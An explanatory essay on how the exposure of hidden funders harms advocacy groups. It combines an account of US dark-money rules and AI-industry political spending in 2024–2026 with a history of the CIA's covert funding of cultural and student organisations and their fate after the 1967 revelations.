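# How Revealed Hidden Sponsorship Damages the Legitimacy of AI Policy Advocacy

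## What hidden sponsorship is and how advocacy groups are paid for

Hidden sponsorship means paying for an organisation's advocacy while hiding the payer's identity from the organisation's audience, partners or members. During the 2024 US presidential election, a nonprofit named Building America's Future gave more than $35 million to political committees whose advertisements appeared to support Kamala Harris but misrepresented her campaign's policies as divisive. According to Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, the law did not require the nonprofit to name its donors, who reportedly included Elon Musk, Donald Trump's largest supporter.

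The hidden sponsor can be a company, a government, a foundation or a rich individual. Its role may be concealed from the general public or from people involved in the advocacy. A coalition may conceal its funder from the charities that sign its letters, or an organisation's president may know the source of the money while the members do not. The CIA secretly funded cultural and student organisations in the 1950s and 1960s, and it called their officers "witting" if they knew who the real sponsor was and "unwitting" if they did not.

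Hidden sponsorship can become public through disclosure, when the sponsor or the group is the first to name the source of the money, or through exposure, when someone else names it, such as a journalist, a rival or an unhappy employee. Some hidden sponsors only give money to an existing group. Others create or control a group that appears independent, which is called a front group. Some present their paid campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens, which is called astroturfing.

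### What does not count

People often describe open sponsorship by an interested party as if it were secret. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July and said that neither gift may be used to help elect anyone. Anthropic has an obvious stake because it would be subject to the rules that Public First Action wants. Readers may well discount the group's arguments for that reason, and they can do so because the funding is public.

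Sponsorship that is disclosed but little noticed is harder to classify as hidden. In the 2026 midterm campaign, one online advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced the money for both to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation it regards as a constraint on innovation. Neither advertisement mentions AI, but public filings showed the whole chain of funding. Voters who never read those filings know no more about the sponsor than if it had been hidden, but a reporter who cites them has not exposed a hidden sponsor.

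Sponsorship that is eventually disclosed can still be hidden if the disclosure comes too late. The Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2026) describes a new committee, Kentucky 4th PAC, that spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a 2026 House primary and did not have to file its first donor report until after the vote. The sponsorship was hidden from voters when they cast their ballots, even if they could look up the donors a month later.

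Suspected but unproven sponsorship needs the most care. A nonprofit with a private donor list has certainly hidden its donors, but nobody can infer from the missing list that a particular company is on it. According to *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the industry-aligned nonprofit Build American AI "almost certainly" has undisclosed donors besides the one on record. That is a sensible inference, but it is not evidence of who those donors are. Showing that a named sponsor paid requires a record of the transfer, a contract, a leaked message or an admission. The report about Musk is stronger evidence than a guess but weaker than a filing.

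### What a hidden payer puts at risk

An advocacy group has legitimacy when legislators, journalists, partners and the public accept that it deserves a hearing. They accept this because they believe the group is honest, independent and entitled to speak for the people it claims to represent.

Hidden sponsorship misleads people mainly about who is speaking. Audiences use the source of a message to decide how far to trust it, and the US Supreme Court relied on this in *Citizens United* (2010), which let corporations and unions spend without limit on elections. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that government may require political spenders to disclose their donors so that voters can "give proper weight to different speakers and messages", as quoted by the Brennan Center. Voters can't do this when the payer is hidden, even if every claim in the advertisement is true. In other cases,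 however, courts have shielded donors' names.

People consider a group independent if they believe it would keep its position even if its funder wanted a different one. Money often comes with conditions, and Anthropic's ban on election spending is a condition that outsiders can read and judge. When a sponsor is secret, outsiders can't see its conditions either. The group may have held its views for years, and the sponsor may have chosen it for that reason. But once the sponsorship is revealed, the group's leaders have to ask people to trust what they say about their motives after they failed to disclose their funding.

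An advocacy group's standing depends on who is behind it. A parents' organisation carries weight because parents belong to it, and if one company pays for it, as OpenAI paid for a child-safety coalition, legislators will want to know how many parents are actually members. Astroturfing deceives people about who is behind a group. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, argues more broadly that the industry's spending drowns out everyday Americans, 70% of whom told Gallup that they oppose the construction of AI data centres in their area. This complaint is about the amount of money, so it applies equally to donors who publish their names.

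A group can lack one of these qualities and still do well. People know that a trade association isn't independent of its member companies, but few mind, because it is honest about them and claims to speak only for them. Secret sponsorship is unusual because revealing it can cast doubt on a group's honesty, independence and standing all at once.

### Who may do what, and who must publish what

US advocacy groups take a handful of legal forms, most of them named after sections of the tax code. The table is based on the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a briefing by congressional tax staff, and, for super PACs, on the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

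| Form | Political work it may do | What the public learns about the money |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited lobbying; no election campaigning | Total income, but no donors' names |
| Private foundation, also 501(c)(3) | No election campaigning; penalty taxes on lobbying | Names of donors who give $5,000 or more in a year |
| Social welfare nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Lobbying; election work, if that is not its primary activity | Total income, but generally no donors' names |
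| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending, independent of candidates; no gifts to federal candidates | Names of donors, in reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) |
| Company | Lobbying; unlimited independent election spending; no gifts to federal candidates | A political gift appears only if the recipient must report it |

The tax rules place tighter restrictions on groups that get larger tax benefits. People who give to a charity can generally deduct the gift from their taxable income, so Congress keeps charities out of elections altogether. People who give to a 501(c)(4) generally get no charitable deduction, and in return the organisation has far more political freedom. It also offers its donors privacy. Since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has reported the amounts of large donations to the tax authority but kept the donors' names in its own records. The Joint Committee on Taxation suggests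 that this relative anonymity is one reason such groups became much more active in campaigns.

The one exception is for advertisements urging people to vote for or against a candidate. A 501(c)(4) that buys them must report larger purchases to the FEC and name anyone who earmarked at least $200 for them. Donors can easily avoid being named by giving for general purposes.

### How a donor's name gets lost

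If a donor gives money to a super PAC to oppose a candidate, the donor's name appears in a public database. To avoid this, the donor can give the money to a 501(c)(4), which passes it to the super PAC. The super PAC then truthfully reports a gift from the 501(c)(4). Everyone has filed the required forms, but none that the public can see names the original donor. The 501(c)(4) is a conduit, an organisation that passes money on so that the first payer does not appear. A committee called SAG PAC worked in a similar way in 2024. It registered in June and promptly spent $7 million opposing Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its main donor was Securing American Greatness, a 501(c)(4), according to the Campaign Legal Center.

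Dark money, meaning political spending whose original donors don't have to be publicly named, now normally takes this route. Massoglia put the total for the 2024 federal elections at $1.9 billion or more, up from $1 billion in 2020. About $1.3 billion of it was gifts to super PACs from nonprofits and shell companies. Nonprofits reported only about $43 million of spending directly to the FEC, down from a peak of $309 million in 2012. None of this is illegal in itself. Because so much of the money takes this route, partial disclosure is more common than full anonymity. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, examined $2.2 billion of broadcast advertisements by outside groups in the 2024 federal races. Groups that disclosed their donors only partially accounted for 68% of the spending, and groups that disclosed none accounted for 12%.

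Whether each group in a chain must report its donors matters more than how many groups the money passes through. Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that appeals to Democrats, and another $20 million to American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. All three must report their donors, so the money can be traced. Public First Action also sends money to three super PACs, but it is a 501(c)(4), which generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. In spring 2026 Transformer worked out that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had passed through it, because Anthropic, the only donor it had named, had barred the use of its gift in elections. By November the transfers that Koltai lists came to $24.3 million, all of it from other donors if the group has kept to Anthropic's condition.

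Sponsors can stay hidden in other ways too. Television advertisements that avoid phrases such as "vote for" generally don't have to be reported unless they run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and online advertisements of that kind don't have to be reported at any time. FEC rules do not cover payments to social media influencers. A company may also go unnamed when its executives give as individuals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives to Leading the Future in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, yet the Brennan Center describes Think Big as funded by OpenAI. The filings show who gave the money, but not whether Brockman or OpenAI is the sponsor in the sense that voters care about.

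### Who pays for AI advocacy

The money comes from AI companies and their executives, investors, and philanthropists and researchers worried about AI risk, and these funders overlap. On the side that wants lighter regulation, Leading the Future's network has taken in $125 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. On the side that wants safeguards, Public First Action and its super PACs had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that by then and has since doubled its contribution. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million to the group's super PAC network. *AI safety money floods into political races*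 (Curi, 2026) also lists individual researchers at AI companies; the Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers back and which has raised $11.7 million; and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has funded AI safety groups for years and has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Both sides therefore have funding from companies with a commercial interest, but how much of the remaining funding is public varies.

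### Who can be hurt by exposure

Exposure has four possible victims, and one can suffer badly while the others get away unharmed.

Revealing a hidden sponsor most obviously harms the advocacy group. Members resign, partners take their names off joint letters, and officials stop returning calls. The sponsor may face lawsuits, angry staff or closer regulation, though a sponsor who expected to be unpopular may have little reputation left to lose. The policy or idea the group argued for also suffers, because exposure gives opponents a reason to stop answering the argument and legislators a reason to keep their distance, even though it doesn't refute the argument. Uninvolved groups lose trust too, and have to prove that they hid nothing. This spillover is the easiest harm to overlook because these groups aren't named in the scandal.

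In each case, secrecy causes only part of the harm. Some sponsors do damage even when their support is public. Brockman openly supported Leading the Future, but he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, Curi reports. Concealment accounts only for the harm beyond what the sponsor's name would have caused if disclosed from the start.

Separating the two is difficult, and the available evidence comes from historians and experimenters, whose methods have different limits. Historians can read in archives what sponsors and officers wrote privately, so they can establish who knew about the sponsorship, what the sponsor asked for and what became of the group decades later. But they cannot observe how the same group would have fared if its sponsor had been open, and they mostly study programmes that were exposed. Experimenters can make that comparison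 by showing similar people the same message with a hidden, named or exposed sponsor and measuring the difference in trust. However, they usually use invented groups and measure reactions over minutes, while a real scandal runs for months among people who already have loyalties.

The only evidence on the AI disputes so far comes from case reports, which reporters and watchdogs assemble from filings, leaks and interviews. These reports trace money well but are poor at isolating its effects. In the 2026 midterms, for example, all ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or an allied group, Tomorrow Together, set out to defeat in the general election lost. Their losses may not show that voters punish AI industry money, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cautions that the effects of the money are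 hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

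## Archives: how the CIA hid its funding and how it was found, 1950–1967

From about 1950 until 1967 the CIA secretly paid private American organisations to oppose communism abroad. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999) follows three of them through the agency's own files. Warner was deputy chief of the CIA's History Staff and wrote the book for colleagues with security clearances. In a foreword, the agency's chief historian recommended it to intelligence officers and noted that its views were Warner's own.

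Warner also interviewed about three dozen retired managers, case officers and agents, so the book is strong evidence of what CIA staff knew and feared, but weaker evidence about the people who turned against the agency. Warner had sympathies too, and dedicated the book to Michael Josselson, the CIA man who ran one of the three groups.

The book is now partly public. A government appeals panel released one copy in June 2023, available in twelve parts on the National Archives' *2014-090 CIA History* page, and the CIA released another in 2025. The 2023 copy includes the crucial pages on 1964 and 1966 but no budget totals. The 2025 copy includes some of the totals, but the CIA blacked out most of the 1964 and 1966 pages. The passage on how the agency set up its dummy foundations is blank in both copies. The 2023 copy is also missing whole pages from its chapter on one of the groups, the American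 Friends of the Middle East.

### Three groups that had to look independent

The best known of the three, the Congress for Cultural Freedom (CCF), began as a response to Soviet propaganda. In March 1949 American sympathisers and Soviet delegates held a "peace" conference at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York, where speakers accused the United States of warmongering. Sidney Hook, a philosopher and former radical, organised a noisy counter-campaign with the help of anti-communist trade unions. The CIA's new covert-action office wanted to repeat Hook's success in Europe.

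In August 1949 Melvin Lasky, an American journalist in Berlin, and two German ex-communists sketched a plan for an international meeting of the non-communist left. Josselson, who joined the CIA's covert-action office a month later, reworked it into a conference on culture and sent it to Washington in January 1950. Frank Wisner, who ran the office, approved $50,000. The conference opened in West Berlin on 26 June, a day after North Korea invaded the South. It drew almost 200 delegates, and 15,000 people came to the closing rally.

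In November the CCF became a permanent body and moved to Paris, where Josselson was its administrative secretary for most of the next 17 years. It aimed to persuade intellectuals, especially Europeans drawn to communism or neutrality, that communism was the enemy of art and free thought. According to the CIA's *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, the CCF published journals such as *Encounter* and held dozens of conferences.

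Students founded the National Student Association, a confederation of American student governments, in 1947 without help from the CIA. CIA money later turned it towards international work. The CIA created the American Friends of the Middle East to turn Muslims away from communism. The agency supplied most of the operating budget of both groups.

The groups were useful because foreigners did not take them for arms of the US government. A foreign student could dismiss an American diplomat's view of Soviet youth festivals more easily than the same view from another student. To protect this appearance of independence, Wisner forced Lasky out of the CCF in 1950. Lasky worked for the American occupation authorities in Germany, and Wisner feared that his prominence would help the group's critics. Communist newspapers had already called Lasky an agent of the American secret service, though according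 to Warner he did not know at the time that the CIA was involved.

Secrecy also kept the money out of congressional debate. The National Security Council gave the CIA the job of psychological warfare in 1947 partly because the agency controlled "unvouchered" funds, which it could spend without asking Congress for a new appropriation. Congress was willing to pay for openly anti-communist propaganda, especially after the Korean War began. But the covert-action office had decided to back socialists and social democrats because it thought they could compete with communists for the same supporters. Few politicians at the time would have wanted to defend a public vote for that. In 1961 Cord Meyer, who had run the programme since 1954, told the State Department that there was no politically or legally acceptable alternative to covert funding. Some members of Congress did know about the funding,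 and Senator Richard Russell, who dominated the Senate's oversight of intelligence, promoted the student programme.

The student association was a special case because the CIA also had to hide the money from the group itself. In February 1951 a CIA officer reported that the students had never knowingly taken government money, for fear of compromising their independence. Their president, Allard Lowenstein, later said he had turned down an offer to pay for a trip to Stockholm because the person making it would not name the source of the money. But the association officers who ran its international work were desperate for funds, and the State Department had none to offer. The CIA gained access to the association through a few of these officers.

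### How the money travelled

In the earliest operations, a CIA officer might hand over cash and say that it came from an anonymous donor. In 1950 the student association needed money to send delegates to a congress in Prague. Fred Houghteling, its executive secretary, later recalled that three men drove him to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin. They told him that the government would pay, reportedly $10,000 to $12,000, but would make the money appear to come from two wealthy philanthropists. A few weeks later Houghteling went to Chicago to ask the two for a donation, taking along a colleague who did not know about the arrangement and could honestly describe the trip afterwards as a successful appeal.

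This worked for a few plane tickets but not for a permanent budget. No single rich individual could plausibly account for such large sums, and a group that spent freely had to be able to say who was paying. *Trial and Error*, the book's chapter on the funding network, describes how the CIA then created its own foundations, which existed mostly on paper. Journalists who later investigated them found that they operated out of law offices.

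The CIA also used genuine foundations, such as the J.M. Kaplan Fund, relying on friendships between its senior officers and wealthy families in the north-eastern United States. A paper foundation would give money to a genuine one, which passed it on as a grant to the group the CIA wanted to fund. The group could then truthfully name a respectable donor.

The sums going into and out of the foundations often matched. In 1964 the Price Fund, a CIA paper foundation in New York, gave $6,000 to the Sidney and Esther Rabb Charitable Foundation, which gave the student association $6,000 the same year to pay off a debt. The Rabb Foundation also received $15,000 from the Independence Foundation in Boston and soon afterwards passed $15,000 to the Farfield Foundation, the CCF's main patron. Its outgoing grants alone made the Rabb Foundation look like a charity interested in students and culture, but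 anyone who compared them with the money coming in would have wondered why it never seemed to spend its own.

By the 1960s the CIA's funding network was large. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, counted 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations had made between 1963 and 1966, excluding the large Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. At least 108 of the grants, or about 15%, included CIA money, as did nearly half of the grants for international activities.

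In each group, a few people knew about the CIA's role and dealt with the agency on behalf of colleagues who did not. When the CCF became permanent, apparently only one of the seven members of its executive committee, the trade unionist Irving Brown, knew. Another member, the poet Stephen Spender, seems to have asked questions later. Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1964*, a page on a wiki about lobbying and propaganda, records that John Thompson wrote to Spender in May 1964, denying that the Farfield Foundation was a government front. At the student association, officers who knew helped to choose their successors, and some went on to work for the CIA.

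The CIA rarely intervened in the students' political debates, and there is little sign that it dictated positions to them. Its influence came from what it chose to fund. In 1950 the association's leaders did not want to help found a rival to the Soviet-dominated union, because doing so would split the international student movement. By 1952 its delegates were helping to found one with CIA backing. The Korean War and Stalin's conduct might have brought them to the same position without the money. Warner suspects that the money made a difference, and compares secret subsidies to a measurement that changes the thing being measured.

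The officers who knew about the CIA funding also had to explain the money to everyone else. According to *The Secret Alliance*, the book's chapter on the students, people regularly asked the association's international vice president how a student group could afford representatives in Asia and Europe, and why the generous foundations behind them would not pay for anything at home. By the mid-1960s some outsiders had guessed the answer. Activists in a rival group, Students for a Democratic Society, read the association's annual reports and announced that it must be taking government money. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley had worked out that one of its supposed sponsors was a front.

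These suspicions did harm before anyone could prove them. When the association's leaders tried to replace the CIA's money in 1966, their domestic fundraising went fairly well, but few donors wanted to pay for the overseas work. According to Philip Sherburne, the association's president at the time, some had heard the rumours and did not want to get involved. But it took documents, rather than suspicion alone, to force the CIA to stop.

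### Nine years of warnings

In 1957 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced a new form for tax-exempt organisations, the 990-A. Its confidential part listed the gifts a foundation had received, and its public part listed the grants it had made. The instructions were confusing, and accountants often attached both lists to the public part. IRS clerks often missed the mistake, so the names of CIA paper foundations ended up in files that anyone could request. Private foundations must now publish the names of their larger donors.

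Around the same time, a new nonprofit in New York, the Foundation Library Center, began collecting information on thousands of American foundations. Its director wanted to make it easy to tell the real ones from fronts and tax scams. By the summer of 1958, the three CIA offices most responsible for the network had all seen signs of danger.

Senior officials outside the agency noticed the problem next. In February 1961 Dean Rusk, the new secretary of state and a former president of the Rockefeller Foundation, told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that some covert projects might well be made public. He said foundations were sometimes embarrassed to learn that the CIA was partly paying for projects they supported. Dulles never gave him a substantive answer. On 15 April McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent the budget director a memorandum warning of a "real hazard". The anti-communist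 groups were losing their value as their cover grew thinner, and Bundy wanted a study of other ways to fund them. An official at the State Department feared a "cultural U-2 incident", a reference to the American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down the year before. But Meyer persuaded him that the problem was harder than it looked, and the study apparently never appeared.

In 1962 the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, again warned of the risk of discovery. IRS officials who knew about the arrangement had privately cautioned that computerised records and closer audits would eventually expose it. The staff who managed the network replied that the agency's own foundations had had no significant trouble with the IRS. That was true, but the greater danger was that someone outside the IRS would read the files.

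Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, came across the CIA while investigating tax abuse by foundations. He had become interested in the Kaplan Fund, and the IRS told him in confidence that it had CIA ties. He also learned that the CIA had kept using the fund for two years after the IRS told the agency that the fund was under investigation for tax fraud. On 10 August 1964 Patman asked the CIA for a briefing. An officer visited, answered all but one of his questions and promised to return with more information, but Patman never received it.

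On 31 August Patman lost patience and announced in open session that the Kaplan Fund had been a conduit for the CIA. He named eight other funding bodies that had given it money, including the Price Fund. Newspapers carried the story the next day, and one report, *Foundation Mysteries in the CIA* (1964), said the agency had presumably used the fund as a "front". The CIA's director, John McCone, told President Johnson that the agency could do little except keep quiet and find new ways to pay its clients. A *New York Times* editorial objected that secret government money had no place in the cultural and scientific life of a democracy.

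The CIA stopped using the eight foundations its officers called the "Patman Eight". The IRS restricted access to their files and later told its offices to check new forms before making them public. But many forms from the genuine foundations that had taken money from the eight were also misfiled. Meyer's working group did not learn the full extent of this until December 1964. A year later, the CIA reviewed the cover of all its covert-action staff's projects for the first time.

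In April 1966 the *New York Times* reported on the CIA's use of foundations, and early in May the *Nation* followed with more detail. The *Nation* relied on Group Research, an organisation that leaders of the car workers' union had set up to investigate right-wing foundations. That summer Paul Henze, who had studied the network for the CIA, briefed its new director, Richard Helms. Helms asked whether the situation was really that bad, and Henze said it was.

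A report to Henze in October was blunter. It said that CIA grants were easy to spot because they were large and clustered in the small field of international activities. It also said that far more evidence was on public record than anyone had realised, that the story could break "next week, or next month", and that almost nothing could be done to limit the damage. Even so, the agency did not warn Congress or the president's board of intelligence advisers.

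### Why the officials who saw the danger carried on

One reason is that they liked the work and thought it was right. A member of the covert-action staff recalled years later that the case officers often talked about getting out gracefully but stayed because "we loved what we were doing". Their superiors also wanted more of it. In early 1964 Meyer told his staff that they had strong orders to expand the work with students.

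Responsibility was also badly divided. One office ran the groups, another managed the foundations and a third gave legal advice. Each knew only part of the problem, partly because the agency restricted information to those who needed it. Only a handful of officers managed the foundations for the whole programme, and they spent most of their time on paperwork. Officials expected leaks after 1964, but they assumed these would come one at a time.

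By then it was also hard for the CIA to stop the funding. Without it, the student association might have gone bankrupt, and its young male staff might have lost their jobs and their exemption from the military draft. The agency couldn't simply switch to untainted foundations, because records already linked the groups to the tainted ones. Warner argues that the design was flawed from the start because the groups needed donors that were both plausible and secret, requirements that "ultimately proved mutually contradictory". Only a registered foundation could explain such large sums, and it had to file tax forms.

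This explanation fits the evidence better than carelessness alone, though there was plenty of carelessness. Officials paid some attention to the danger, and by late 1966 they were withdrawing from all three groups. But they began too late, and the withdrawal helped cause the exposure.

### How *Ramparts* followed the money

Sherburne became president of the student association in 1965 and privately resolved to end its dependence on the CIA. The agency cut its subsidy. In March 1966 Sherburne had lunch with Michael Wood, the association's director of development, who did not understand why he could not take full charge of fundraising. Sherburne told him that the CIA was the reason. That September Sherburne's successor, Eugene Groves, cut costs to reduce the association's deficit, and Wood lost his job. Soon afterwards Wood took a 50-page memorandum to *Ramparts*, a small left-wing magazine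 in California.

*Ramparts* later said that Wood wanted to force the association to break with the CIA. Warner, the CIA's historian, thinks Wood was retaliating for losing his job. Both may be true, and Warner was not well placed to judge. Wood's motive matters less because the magazine could check his story against the financial records.

The reporters started with Patman's list. Four of the eight foundations on it had given money to two Boston foundations, the Independence and the J. Frederick Brown, which shared an address. Both had made grants to the student association and to the American Friends of the Middle East, which the *Nation* had already suggested took CIA money. The reporters then found matching sums at the Rabb Foundation, which linked the Price Fund to the student association and the Independence Foundation to Farfield, and through Farfield to the CCF.

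The CIA had used the same conduits for several groups at once, so reporters who started from the Price Fund reached Farfield, the CCF and the students, none of which Patman had mentioned. Each foundation linked all the groups it had paid, and those groups in turn led to the other foundations that had paid them. A separate conduit for each group would probably have contained the damage, but the agency had dozens of projects to fund and a limited number of respectable foundations willing to help. By August 1966, according to the October report, none of the CIA's major projects using foundations was safe.

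Groves learned on New Year's Day 1967 that *Ramparts* was preparing an article. Three weeks later he and Sherburne begged Wood to retract his story, partly because they feared for one of their exchange students in Poland. When that failed, Groves tried to get the US government to admit its role, hoping to protect the association's tax exemption and its staff's draft deferments.

On 13 February, *New York Times* reporter Neil Sheehan saw a full-page advertisement that *Ramparts* had bought in the next day's paper to announce its findings. He called Groves and read it to him, and Groves confirmed that the association's international programme had received CIA money since the early 1950s. Groves was the first leader of any of the groups to admit CIA funding publicly, but he had little choice, since *Ramparts* would have revealed it the next morning anyway. Before the end of the month, the *Washington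 Post* had printed a diagram of the whole funding network, which Warner calls "largely accurate".

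## Archives: what happened to the groups after exposure

When Groves admitted that the student association had taken CIA money, reporters had proof that the foundations behind it were conduits, and they began looking for everyone else those foundations had paid. The *New York Times* assigned five men full time to the agency's finances, according to Kramer's *CIA Will Survive, But a Discredited NSA Must Build Itself an 'Emancipated' Image* (1967), a report for Harvard's student newspaper. Warner's CIA history records that in less than a week the press had exposed secret funding of dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations. Officials in Washington began calling the agency's former clients "the orphans", and by May Time's *How to Care for the CIA Orphans* (1967) put their number at nearly 100. The groups' fates differed widely, and some of the worst damage occurred far from Washington.

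### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The CCF was in trouble before *Ramparts* published anything. In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked it and its London monthly, *Encounter*, to the CIA's funding network, and its affiliates in India and the Middle East immediately ran into difficulty. Josselson had asked the Ford Foundation early that year to take over the whole programme, and the article sped up the talks. It helped that McGeorge Bundy, who had warned in 1961 that the cover was weakening, had just moved from the White House to Ford. Warner writes that the CIA cut its ties to the CCF that September, so the group already had an open sponsor when the scandal broke five months later.

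The change of funder did not protect it, because the same people were still in charge and still denying the past. Their denials lost credibility on 20 May 1967, when Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible for the CCF in the early 1950s, published "I'm Glad the CIA Is 'Immoral'" in the *Saturday Evening Post*. Braden meant to defend the agency, but he also disclosed that it had placed agents in the CCF's secretariat and in *Encounter*'s editorial offices.

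Josselson and his colleague John Hunt admitted their CIA connections to the CCF's General Assembly and offered to resign, but insisted that the organisation had always been independent. The Assembly merely "noted" the resignations, condemned the CIA and defended the CCF's achievements. That compromise lasted until September, when the Assembly renamed the group the International Association for Cultural Freedom and made Shepard Stone of the Ford Foundation its president. Josselson and Hunt then left. The Ford Foundation's money ran out at the end of 1972, Stone left in 1974, and the association dissolved early in 1979.

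It is hard to say how much of this decline came from the scandal. *'Our greatest asset'*, Harding's study of *Encounter*, quotes the historian Giles Scott-Smith's judgement that exposure "irreparably damaged" the group's legitimacy. Warner puts more weight on the loss of Josselson, who had held the organisation together, and on successors who cared less about opposing communism. The secretary of the Australian affiliate wrote in 1969 that his group had more freedom under Stone, but only because the new managers "don't seem to give a damn". A shortage of money cannot explain the first years of the decline, since Ford was funding the organisation. Scott-Smith's and Warner's explanations overlap, because exposure also drove Josselson out.

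### *Encounter*

*Encounter* lost two of its editors and about a third of its readers but continued for another 23 years. Stephen Spender, a co-founder, had already asked where its money came from. He and his fellow editor Frank Kermode received new assurances in 1966, after the *New York Times* article. Both resigned when Braden's account appeared, complaining that past denials had deceived them.

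Braden had written that a CIA agent became an editor of the magazine but did not name the agent, so suspicion fell on everyone who had held the job. Melvin Lasky, the remaining editor, told the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that any agent could only have been Spender or Irving Kristol, an earlier co-editor. Kristol threatened to sue Braden, according to The Common Reader's *Stephen Spender and the CIA*. Most outsiders suspected Lasky. He later admitted he had long known that the CIA funded the CCF, though Harding finds no public evidence that he was an agent.

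*Encounter* had also damaged itself before Braden wrote about it. In May 1966 the Irish writer and former diplomat Conor Cruise O'Brien gave a lecture in New York accusing the magazine of serving Washington's interests and arguing that honest contributors had unknowingly lent it their credibility. In the quarrel that followed, O'Brien won a libel suit against the editors, so the magazine suffered a public defeat over its response to a critic as well as over its funding.

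Lasky had raised Encounter's circulation to over 30,000, and he kept about 20,000 readers after the scandal. The International Publishing Corporation, a London company, took on the magazine's costs, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, now renamed, continued to back it, and it lasted until 1990. It probably survived partly because readers could see for themselves what it contained. Karl Miller, the editor who had commissioned an earlier attack on it by O'Brien, remarked that there could be no such thing as a secret magazine, because anyone could read it.

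The archives also contain evidence that *Encounter*'s defenders can cite. Harding reports only two cases in which Josselson stopped an article, and one of those articles then appeared in a sister journal. Even so, the magazine's work lost much of its standing. *Encounter* had done a great deal to introduce British readers to American literature, and Harding thinks this contribution has been almost entirely forgotten because of the source of the magazine's funding.

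### The student association

The student association had more to lose at first. At international conferences, its delegates liked to point out that theirs, unlike other national student unions, took no government money. Kramer thought that losing this claim to independence might have damaged the group beyond repair. In August 1967, Groves told the members that the CIA had paid the association more than $3.3 million since 1952 and had at one point supplied 91% of its budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ties With CIA Got NSA Deferments, 91% of Funds* (1967). Groves acknowledged that the agency had protected the group from Senator Joseph McCarthy and helped some people get draft deferments, but said that CIA headquarters had held the power.

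The association's member colleges were forgiving at first. Dozens sent telegrams of support in the first week, none left, and a few new colleges asked to join. By August only one college, in Greeley, Colorado, had quit, and Brandeis University had suspended its membership for a year. Spong (1967), in *C.I.A. and the Campuses*, called the association "bloody but only slightly bowed". The larger losses came later, so a count taken six months after the exposure would have missed them. Browning, a student journalist at the University of Michigan, wrote that the student governments at Michigan, Chicago and Wisconsin had since "cleansed themselves of membership", which suggests the CIA affair was still on their minds.

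The colleges' first reaction makes sense if they saw themselves as victims of the deception. The association also did much of what an exposed group can do. Its president confirmed the story, it offered to open all its files to a congressional investigation, and by August it had cut its last ties to the CIA and taken over the title to its headquarters. Its leaders faced a harder audience abroad. They wrote frantically to student unions around the world to explain themselves, but foreign governments and students now had good reason to suspect any American who came on the association's behalf.

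Johnston (2009) reports in *The United States National Student Association* that the group lost its non-profit status after a tax investigation in the early 1970s. The loss cut it off from the foundation grants it had come to rely on. It drifted for several years and merged with a student lobbying group in 1978. It is unclear whether the CIA affair had anything to do with the tax investigation, although Groves believed that the agency had probably supported the association's original application for its exemption.

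Johnston treats the CIA's departure as both a loss and a gain for the association. The agency's money had brought stability, but the accompanying preoccupation with international affairs had sapped the association's vitality, and the group became more responsive to its members as the relationship fell apart. Its successor, the United States Student Association, was the first version of the organisation to get most of its income from its members.

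### Magazines in Beirut, Kampala and Bombay

The CCF had also paid for magazines in the Arab world, Africa and Asia, where governments were more willing to punish an editor and American money already aroused suspicion. *Hiwar*, an Arabic literary journal that the CCF founded in Beirut in 1962, collapsed within about a year of the first *New York Times* article. *Bread or Freedom* (Holt, 2013) shows that before the first issue, friends of its editor, the Palestinian poet Tawfiq Sayigh, asked him whether the CCF was Zionist, and one wondered how he could cooperate with "these spies". In 1965 the Egyptian writer Yusuf Idris turned down the journal's $2,800 story prize after warnings in the Egyptian press.

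In 1966 a Cairo paper, *Ruz al-Yusuf*, picked up the American report of CIA funding for *Hiwar*. Egypt banned the journal, and Egyptian writers boycotted it. Unsi al-Hajj, a contributor himself, declared that everyone who had written for it was a traitor, whether they had known about the money or not. He then mocked the idea, imagining an Iraqi poet as James Bond and asking who had fooled whom if the CIA had paid Marxists to publish.

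One of the issues of *Hiwar* that Egypt kept out contained all of Tayeb Salih's novel *Season of Migration to the North*. The Cairo critic whose article made Salih famous felt obliged to assure readers that the novelist had no connection with the CCF, and regretted that the book had appeared in *Hiwar*. Salih's reputation survived, but he needed someone to vouch for him, which British contributors to *Encounter* mostly did not.

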